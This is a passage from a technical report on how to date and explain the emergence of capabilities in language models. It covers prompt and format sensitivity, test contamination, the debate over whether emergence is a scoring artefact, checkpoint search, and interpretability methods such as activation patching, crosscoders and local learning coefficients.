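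Testing every model with the same prompt can also mislead, because some prompts help only some models. Wei and colleagues collected results in which chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion weights or more. It makes sense to try several prompts on each model and compare the best results, though if the old model fails, this shows only that it failed with the prompts tried.

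The format of the questions also matters. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of an Olmo model with 7 billion weights. They tested each fact in six formats, such as completing "The capital city of France is", choosing from a list of cities, or judging whether a statement was true. If a model keeps each fact in one place, it should be able to retrieve a fact in a second format once it can retrieve it in the first and is competent at the second. In 47.9% of the cases they tested, it couldn't do so by the expected checkpoint. An investigator who used only one format could easily have concluded that the model didn't know the fact. The study tested simple facts, and it is unclear whether skills like debugging also depend on the format of the test, but it seems risky to declare any capability absent after one kind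 of test.

### Had the model seen the test?

Contamination means that the training data included test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, and if it does, the investigator should explain memorisation rather than a new skill.

Developers check whether the training data contains test material by comparing the two. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It combined searches for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Combining these methods helps because a paraphrased test item can escape a search for matching text, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes. Test material can also enter through datasets built from a benchmark. Comparing meanings is practical for a few thousand tasks but much harder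 for trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

A team can also leak information about a test without training on it. *BAITBENCH* describes how this happens when people repeatedly query the same held-out questions. If the debugging team trained twenty versions of its model and kept the one with the best score, part of that score would be luck. The team can guard against both problems by writing new broken programs after training and testing the chosen model on those.

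Legitimate practice for a test is harder to classify. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes leaked test data from "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test when deciding how to train. A developer might include many multiple-choice questions because it knows that important benchmarks use them. The model then improves at the format as well as the subject. On MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models seemed to use computing power more efficiently than older ones. After they adjusted for this kind of training, the difference disappeared, and accuracy began to rise in much smaller models. A developer comparing two of its own models could make the comparison fair by giving both the same practice at the test format before testing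 them.

### Did the scoring rule create the jump?

The best-known dispute about measurement began with a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, which listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. The size at which an ability seemed to appear varied between model families. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion weights and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights succeeded while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near chance, so size alone couldn't explain the abilities.

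"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" notes that scoring might exaggerate the jumps in performance between smaller and larger models, since a rule that accepts only an exact match gives no credit for getting most of a long answer right. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. The paper describes scoring as an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

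In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the concern about scoring into a quantitative argument. Suppose the loss per token, $\ell$, falls smoothly as the number of weights, $N$, increases:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which also changes smoothly. But if an answer has $K$ tokens and all of them must be right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

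$$P(\text{whole answer correct}) \approx p^K$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The step from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors from the average answer but raises the whole-answer score by only 11 points. The next step removes half as many errors and raises the score by 49 points. Someone looking only at the whole-answer score would date the ability to the second step, although most of the drop in errors came in the first.

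The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. They therefore tested it on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, performance improved steadily with model size.

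Small tests make jumps look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and it takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also explained jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where the score depends on which option has the highest probability. If the right option rises smoothly from 0.30 to 0.40 while its nearest rival stays at 0.35, the score for that question jumps from 0 to 1 as the right option passes 0.35. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, multiple-choice grading and exact matching accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. For LaMDA, the jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the model's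 probabilities directly. They also deliberately produced a sudden "ability" in small image-reconstruction networks, whose error fell steadily with size, by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

### What is left to explain

Schaeffer and colleagues added that models might still have emergent abilities, and that they had shown only that some claimed ones were probably mirages. The US House Science Committee overstated this finding when, according to CSET, it described the 2022 paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

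Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the new work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. CSET points out that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice, since a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all. Researchers had also found the smoother measures only after seeing the jumps, so it's unclear whether anyone could have used them to predict the jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that better measures smooth some jumps but other discontinuities remain, including in how models reorganise internally. By contrast, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that adjusting for training on the test task largely removed emergence, including in cases that the choice of score couldn't explain. The October 2026 review *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness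 of emergence as contested.

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides put too much weight on suddenness. In physics, a property is emergent when many parts organise themselves so that a much simpler description predicts what they do. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues would likewise reserve the word for capabilities that come with a new and simpler organisation inside the network. A capability that developed gradually could then be emergent, and a sudden one might not be, because a program that works only once its last piece is in place also produces a jump. They add that people who claim emergence usually assume the ability is new, doesn't rely on memorised data, is absent from simpler models and is unexpected given the training data. According to them, nobody has conclusively verified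 these assumptions.

If the jump disappears under a better score, the investigator no longer has to explain why the capability appeared suddenly, but still has to explain what in training raised the model's accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.95. The search for a cause should cover the whole rise, including the early part when the headline score barely moved. An investigator who looks only at what the model trained on just before the jump may miss the data that caused most of the improvement.

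### Sudden gains behind a smooth loss

An average can also make sudden changes look gradual. For example, if a model learns 100 skills at evenly spaced points in the run, and each lowers the total loss by 0.01 in a short burst, the total falls by 1 in what looks like a steady decline.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such bursts in a model with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. They first split the loss by example and grouped output tokens whose losses fell at similar times. The groups largely separated the digits of the answer, because the model learned different positions at different times. They didn't isolate carrying, which means adding the 1 left over from the column to the right. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one.

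One token may depend on several skills, so they also divided each change in the loss by the direction in which the weights were moving. If $\Delta L(x)$ is the change in the loss on an example $x$ from one measurement to the next, the idea is approximately

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b s_b(x)\, m_b$$

Each $b$ is a direction in the space of possible weights. The slope $s_b(x)$ measures how steeply the loss on this example changes in that direction, and $m_b$ measures how far training moved the weights that way. Their full method adds a correction for curvature. When they grouped tokens by these separate contributions, the share of carries in the best group rose to 97%. About 36% of the groups had a burst of learning after the total loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups formed by example alone.

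Kangaslahti and colleagues found similar bursts in a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, including one for predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method could help an investigator notice skills that nobody thought to test, but it is far from practical for frontier models. The researchers measured the arithmetic model every 20 steps, and they acknowledge that saving checkpoints this often and calculating the directions may take too many resources for larger models.

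### Dating by checkpoint

Once the test and scoring rule are settled, an investigator can run the test on saved checkpoints and find the earliest one that passes. A strict rule might require the correct token to be the model's top choice, as in the definition by Baherwani and colleagues, while a test of many questions needs a pass mark. The date depends on both the test and the scoring rule. Elhelo and colleagues counted a question format as learned once the model could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the 230 facts in it. By that standard, their 7-billion-weight model learned to complete sentences by step 70,000 and to answer multiple-choice questions by step 99,000, but it did not learn to pick out the wrong answer from two options until step 868,000. Some of that delay probably reflects the difficulty of the format, so none of these steps is simply the date when the model learned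 the facts.

An investigator can avoid the expense of testing every checkpoint by testing the middle one, keeping the half that must contain the change, and repeating. This takes about seven tests for 100 checkpoints. It works only if the model keeps a skill after gaining it, and models sometimes lose skills. Elhelo and colleagues set aside 175 of 1,380 combinations of fact and format because the model had lost either the fact or its competence at the format by the time of the comparison. Suppose a skill appears at step 200,000, disappears at 450,000 and returns at 550,000 in a run of a million steps. The model fails the first test, at step 500,000, so the investigator searches the second half and dates the skill to its return. It is safer to test every tenth checkpoint first and then search by halving within the gap where the skill first appeared.

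The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely any search can date a capability. If the model fails at one checkpoint and passes at the next, the capability crossed the pass mark somewhere in between. Elhelo and colleagues used 97 pretraining checkpoints of a 32-billion-weight Olmo model, which was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Neighbouring checkpoints were therefore about 57 billion tokens apart, which leaves a lot of text to search for a cause. The researchers had only one checkpoint for each post-training stage, so if a capability first appeared in post-training, they could identify the stage but not when in that stage it appeared.

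Wide spacing between checkpoints also hides whether a change was sudden. Elhelo and colleagues' checkpoints for the 7-billion-weight model were about 14,000 steps apart. If the model had learned something gradually over 10,000 steps, it could have failed completely at one checkpoint and passed easily at the next. A developer that kept everything needed to resume training can check by rerunning the steps between the two checkpoints and saving more often, provided the rerun follows the same course as the original.

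Knowing when a capability appeared is more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. Data that the model trained on only after the first passing checkpoint can't have caused the capability to appear. Data from just before that checkpoint may have supplied the last thing the model needed, but much earlier data may have been just as necessary.

### Testing while the model is still training

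A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing its tests before training starts and saving checkpoints more often when a score begins to move. It can also record the probability of each correct token, which may rise long before the model gets whole answers right. In the ten-token example, an alarm set at 60% accuracy on whole answers would not go off until accuracy per token reached 0.95.

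This is easier for arithmetic than for the capabilities that worry people most. CSET describes a RAND Corporation trial in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with help from a language model. Developing and running the trial took almost a year after GPT-4's release, so nobody could repeat it at every checkpoint. A developer would need a quicker substitute, and CSET thinks finding a smooth measure for something this complex would not be straightforward.

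Laboratories already compare the loss with forecasts during a run, although Biderman and colleagues appear to know this only from personal communication and know of no clear public account of it. They also describe earlier work in which a model's intermediate checkpoints predicted how much text it would memorise by the end of training better than smaller, fully trained models did. That is a reason to test during a run, but a laboratory that monitors the loss may not test each checkpoint for dangerous skills. CSET says in an explainer that developers test for capabilities only after training, but this general remark is weak evidence about any particular laboratory. An auditor would have to ask each developer which checkpoints it tested, with what prompts and tools, and whether it kept the results.

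## Finding the change inside the model

Suppose the checkpoints show that the debugging model first repaired broken programs between step 60,000 and step 61,000. Those 1,000 updates changed almost every weight in the network, and most of those changes had nothing to do with debugging. To find what gave the model the skill, an investigator can make a suspected change by hand, in an earlier checkpoint or during training, and see whether the skill appears or disappears. The investigator can also track the model's parts through training and look for one that changed when the skill appeared. This method is less direct and gives weaker evidence, but it can reveal changes that nobody suspected.

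Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. A layer usually contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token separately. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one to that token and the ones before it, then mixes information from them in those proportions. The table of these weights for a whole text is called the head's attention pattern.

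### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism of this kind continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a story mentions "Zorvan Pell", where each name is one token, and "Zorvan" appears again a page later. A head in an early layer has already added to each token some information about the token before it, so "Pell" carries the information that it followed "Zorvan". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this information to find "Pell" and raises the probability that it comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including names that never occurred in the training data.

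*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined whether these heads explain in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts a text better the more of it the model has read. The paper measured this as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a lower score means more in-context learning. For example, if the loss were 2.6 on the 500th token and 3.0 on the 50th, the score would be −0.4.

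"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early period. During the same period, the models acquired most of their in-context learning and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models can't form induction heads because the mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

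Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning might appear together because they share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads could form. The jump shifted with them. They also used ablation, removing a component's contribution while a trained model runs and measuring what gets worse. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

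"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has weaker evidence for larger models. For small models without MLPs, the paper describes its evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal. For large models the evidence is correlational, and the argument relies partly on how smoothly the measurements change from small models to large ones.

Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate. Suppose a head directly adds 3 points to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the final score by only 1. Other components have made up the remaining 2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this gap for individual heads and found that other components compensated, though imperfectly, for the loss of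 many heads in later layers. This is the preemption problem again, with the backup inside the network.

### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Adding a mechanism to a checkpoint that lacks the skill mostly avoids the backup problem, because there is no working skill for other components to keep working. In activation patching, researchers copy internal activity from one run or checkpoint into another to see whether the behaviour transfers too. Baherwani and colleagues did this with attention patterns in the Pythia models described earlier, which have 14 to 410 million weights.

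For each model that learned a task, the researchers took the first checkpoint that solved it and the checkpoint just before. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run. Baherwani's own plain-language account, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), describes a model with 410 million weights learning to copy a string of numbers. The probability it gave the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. Probability is a continuous measure, so this jump was not created by a pass mark. The rise could still have taken several hundred steps.

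The patching procedure was as follows:

1. Run the later checkpoint on a prompt and record one head's attention pattern.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replace the same head's pattern with the recorded one.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct token rises.
4. Repeat this for the other heads, then patch in the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest increases.

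A head's output is $SV$, where $S$ is the attention pattern, which sets how much each token contributes, and $V$ is the information available at each token. The patch replaces $S$ with $S'$, the later checkpoint's attention pattern, and keeps the earlier checkpoint's $V$. Attention to the first token of the text is common in trained models and reveals little about the task, so Baherwani and colleagues left out heads that mainly changed by attending more to it.

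Patching these heads recovered most of the gain, and patching more of them recovered more of it. On the copying task, patching two heads was enough to recover most of the gain. Before the jump, both heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended mainly to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied, much like the two parts of an induction mechanism.

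Baherwani and colleagues found the same general pattern on three other tasks: finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person at the end of a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. Before the jump on the naming task, one head put a lot of attention on "John" when the model had to produce the name, and afterwards most of its attention went to "Mary". As with copying, larger models learned these tasks earlier and with more of their seeds, but the naming task was hard enough that most seeds still hadn't learned it in models with around 124 million weights.

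### What the patch establishes

The new attention patterns were sufficient for most of the ability when everything else came from the earlier checkpoint. "Sufficient" here means that the patterns guarantee this result in that one checkpoint. The earlier model could therefore already do nearly everything the task required once it had the right information in the right place.

The patch doesn't show which weights changed. A head computes its attention pattern from information that earlier layers pass to it, so the important update may have been in those layers and not in the head. The patch also gives the earlier model a pattern that the later model computed for the same prompt. This shows that the earlier model's difficulty was in computing the pattern, but that model still can't compute the right one for a new prompt.

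The set of heads also depends on the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in seven of the models with 410 million weights. On average, two prompts shared about six heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The number ranged from two to ten depending on the seed. A model could also learn to copy one string earlier than another. An investigator who patches a single prompt may therefore find a real mechanism but overstate how much of the skill it covers.

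### Why the patterns appeared when they did

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks where they could specify it. In one, the model reads 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic is easy once the model has learned which three positions matter for each output.

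A one-layer transformer with eight attention heads learned this task one output bit at a time. The loss for each bit stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly as two heads concentrated on the right positions. The order in which the model learned the bits varied with the random seed. When the researchers biased the heads towards the correct positions from the start, the flat periods disappeared and the model learned the task almost immediately.

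The number of relevant positions mattered too. Patterns that used about half the positions were the hardest to learn, and there are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16, compared with 560 ways to choose three. With 32 input bits, models rarely learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one position or on all of them. Baherwani suggests that training works like a search through possible patterns. This fits the finding that adding heads helped more than making each head bigger, because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. It would also explain why larger models tend to acquire these abilities sooner.

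The second artificial task shows the effect of longer texts. The model had to predict each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was the same as for short rows. With a bias towards the correct cells, it began to improve after about 100 steps.

These experiments explain why a pattern can take a long time to appear and why its timing depends on the seed, but not why a particular Pythia model learned to copy numbers at one step rather than 20,000 steps earlier, or which text it learned this from. The patterns in the artificial tasks depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a matching token wherever it occurs. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that patterns that don't depend on fixed positions may behave differently.

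### Several circuits for one behaviour

If two different circuits each reproduce a behaviour, an investigator may trace the origin of the wrong one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often different circuits reproduce the same behaviour in networks small enough for them to check every candidate. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could instead check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These methods always give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

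Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies for explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then interpret its parts. They found many circuits that reproduced the outputs perfectly, and more than one valid interpretation of a single circuit. The second is to propose an algorithm and look for where the network might carry it out. Researchers test a proposed location by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the two still give the same output. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several locations.

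Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. The competing explanations in their experiments conflicted, because they involved different algorithms or the same algorithm in different places. In other cases, two circuits that look different could turn out to be the same mechanism described in more or less detail.

This is a serious problem for explaining where a capability came from. One candidate circuit for debugging might have been complete by step 5,000 and another only by step 60,500, so the investigator would examine different data depending on the candidate. Saved checkpoints can help rule out candidates, because a circuit that was already complete in a checkpoint that couldn't debug isn't what changed. One candidate or several might remain, and we can't assume that the number found in a six-unit network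 is a guide to the number in a large one.

### Preventing a mechanism from forming

Even a perfect patch can't show that a model needed a mechanism in order to learn, because the mechanism may be needed only during training, like the scaffolding used to build a tower. Tests on the finished model can also make a mechanism look useful when it isn't. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, note that a structure might form early, lose its use and become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. They therefore tested a mechanism by interfering with it while the model was still learning.

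Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base, a model of about 110 million weights that learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some of its attention heads come to concentrate on grammatically related words. In "the dog chased noisy birds", one head might link "birds" to "noisy" and another to "chased". They call this syntactic attention structure. With all three random seeds, it appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

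Soon afterwards, the model's accuracy on BLiMP began to rise. BLiMP is a test made of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model gets a pair right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher. Guessing would get about half the pairs right.

To suppress the structure, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{usual}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

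Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest share of attention between the two words. With a positive $\lambda$, training pushes the model away from linking related words. A negative $\lambda$ rewards it for doing so. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention structure | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
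| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the sudden improvement in grammar didn't happen. They conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. No one could have learned this from the finished models, because the amount of structure didn't correlate with the models' abilities across ordinary runs with different seeds.

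"Necessary" is somewhat too strong, because the suppressed models still scored 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. They kept roughly 70% of the normal models' advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what the structure provided. The penalty may also harm performance in another way, because it discourages the model from using some of the most informative words in the sentence. Penalising attention between unrelated words would help show how much of the damage comes from this.

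In the last two rows of the table, rewarding the structure produced more of it but didn't improve grammar and made the loss much worse, while briefly suppressing it helped slightly. That benefit faded in longer runs. With the structure suppressed, the model began to learn another strategy at around step 6,000, and if the suppression lasted too long, the structure never suddenly appeared. Whether a mechanism forms may therefore depend on what else the model has already learned, as well as on the data.

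Retraining a model while suppressing a structure is the strongest test in this section of whether the capability needs that structure to develop. It is probably also the hardest to use on a frontier model, because the investigator has to know which structure to suppress, find a way to penalise it, and train the model again.

### Following features across checkpoints

To use patching or suppression, researchers first need a candidate part of the model to test. They can find one by looking for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that stand for something a person can name, such as "plural noun". A layer's activity at a given token is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the Pythia model with 160 million weights. Models seem to represent many more features than there are numbers in the list by using overlapping directions, so a single number rarely corresponds to one feature.

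A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate the features mixed together in the model's activity. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each moment of activity as a sum of just a few of them. But if we train a separate dictionary on each checkpoint, entry 500 in one need not match entry 500 in another. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints.

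Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Write $a^{\theta}(x)$ for the activity of checkpoint $\theta$ at token $x$. The crosscoder computes a list of feature strengths, $f(x)$, and uses it to reconstruct the activity of every checkpoint:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}$$

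The feature strengths are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own matrix $W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}$, which contains a direction for every feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features, with a larger penalty for longer directions. If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, the best solution is to shrink its direction there almost to zero. The length of the direction at each checkpoint therefore shows when the feature formed. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect features directly from the activity, and the classifiers made fewer errors where the directions were longer.

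Most features that formed during training began forming around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually. Before that, the models were mainly learning how often single words and pairs of words occur, as in the small models that Trott describes. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

In the model with 6.9 billion weights, features that track the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction depends on information about previous tokens. But the induction features appeared over a far wider range than the short early period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, so an investigator shouldn't assume that a feature appeared at the same time as the skill it supports.

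Ge and colleagues connected features to skills in the smaller model, which has 160 million weights. One task was to choose "are" after "The teachers near the desk", where the nearest noun is singular. They estimated each feature's contribution by calculating how much a small change in it would shift the model's preference for the right word. Removing a few dozen of the top features ruined performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk". Several of these were the largest contributor at different points in training, so the mechanism kept changing.

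Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared only three checkpoints at a time, chosen where a model's accuracy or internal activity shifted. They used models of about 1 billion weights from three families, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, with 16,384 features in each dictionary. For every feature they estimated the indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct word would fall if the feature were set to zero. They then divided its size at each checkpoint by the total over all three:

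$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|IE_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |IE_i^{c'}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three successive checkpoints would have shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, so it would have mattered most at the last checkpoint.

Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, the Pythia model's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50% to over 90%. It then stayed level until the last checkpoint studied, at 286 billion tokens. The features behind this ability changed during training. At 1 billion tokens, they included one for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". A feature for plural nouns that describe people had its largest effect at 4 billion tokens, and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had 82% of its effect at the last checkpoint. In BLOOM, which trained on many languages, some features for single languages were replaced by features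 shared between them.

Someone who studied only the final Pythia model could correctly describe how it matches verbs to subjects but be wrong about how it first learned to do so, because several of the features they named would have had little effect on the task when the model's accuracy rose.

Both studies estimate effects from gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues caution that these estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. They also acknowledge that naming features involves judgement and that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

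### Dictionaries that depend on their own seed

Another problem is that the dictionary is also the product of a training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the dictionary's seed. Just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

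*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem is less severe. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a new dictionary, and finds that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and its predictions. Individual unstable features have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. They aren't just noise, though, because dictionaries with different seeds find the same small region of activity but divide it into different features.

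These studies tested ordinary sparse autoencoders, but crosscoders work similarly and probably have the same weakness. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with three seeds and found that all of them reconstructed the models' activity well, but each could still have learned different features. Before claiming that a "mismatched bracket" feature appeared at step 60,000, an investigator should train several crosscoders and check that the feature appears in most of them at about the same step.

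### Measuring how complex each component has become

The local learning coefficient is the most descriptive of these methods. It measures how many ways there are to change a model's weights slightly without making its predictions worse. If almost any small change does damage, the weights have to be set precisely and the coefficient is high. If many changes make no difference, it is low. To put this exactly, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the current loss. The coefficient is then

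$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

If halving the tolerance leaves a quarter of the settings, the coefficient is 2, and if it leaves an eighth, the coefficient is 3. Researchers can't measure the volume of these settings directly in a large space, so they move the weights randomly near their current values and record how much the loss rises on average.

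*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to one attention head at a time by holding all the other weights fixed. The models were two-layer transformers with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The heads' coefficients were similar early in training and then separated. Clustering the heads by how their coefficients changed during training produced groups that matched the roles other methods had identified, such as induction. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients followed simple rules, while those with high coefficients had memorised many common sequences of tokens.

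They also found that two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. This suggested that it had specialised in the patterns found in code. Ablation supported the idea, since removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters. A result like this gives an investigator a clue about which data shaped a component.

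Wang and colleagues also used the method to find a previously unknown circuit. During training, heads in the first layer began to lose what they had learned about simple sequences, which made the researchers suspect that these heads were taking on a new role. Patching showed that a second-layer head had come to depend on them to close nested brackets and quotation marks, at about the time the coefficients had suggested.

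The coefficient shows only that a component is becoming more or less complex on some kind of text. Researchers need ablation or patching to find out whether a skill depends on the change. Estimating the coefficient also requires assuming that the weights have settled at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the values are accurate for transformers, but they have some confidence in how the heads rank against each other.

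### Model size

The models in these studies are small, and the studies with the most direct evidence used some of the smallest:

| Method | Study | Largest model | Ability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching between checkpoints | Baherwani and colleagues | 410 million weights | Copying, continuing lists, naming the right person |
| Suppression during training | Chen and colleagues | About 110 million weights | Grammar |
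| Crosscoder linked to a skill | Bayazit and colleagues | About 1 billion weights | Matching verbs to subjects |
| Crosscoder used to track features | Ge and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | None at this size |
| Local learning coefficient | Wang and colleagues | Two layers, without MLPs | Closing nested brackets |

Olsson and colleagues studied larger models than some of these, but their causal evidence comes from their small models. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 25 times as many weights as the largest model in the table and over 400 times as many as the largest model Baherwani and colleagues patched.

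Patching takes little compute because it only requires running two saved checkpoints, so the main obstacle to using it on a larger model is getting the checkpoints. Crosscoders take more compute because they need two matrices for each checkpoint. With 32 checkpoints and 32,768 features, the crosscoder for one layer of the 6.9-billion-weight model has about 8.6 billion weights. Comparing fewer checkpoints takes much less compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints of a one-billion-weight model takes about six hours on a single high-end chip, and comparing three takes 12 hours, but they expect difficulties beyond 7 billion weights.

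The simplicity of the abilities studied is a bigger limitation than the cost. Each task has a short correct answer, and researchers had a good idea of what the model needed to attend to. A model that repairs a program has to read an error message, find the fault and write a correction, perhaps over thousands of tokens. Patching the first token of the repair could reveal something about how the model found the fault, but would explain only one step of the skill.

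## Tracing the capability to training data

Suppose the developer of the debugging model knows that the skill appeared between steps 60,000 and 61,000 and has found an attention head that helps the model locate faults. The developer still has to find out which training text produced the skill and the head. The most direct test is counterfactual retraining, in which the developer removes the suspected text, retrains the model with everything else unchanged, and checks whether the skill still appears. Each run tests only one suspicion, and a developer with a million candidate documents can't do a million runs, so researchers use training data attribution to estimate the results of retraining. These estimates can be badly wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare some of them with real retraining.

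### The influence of one example

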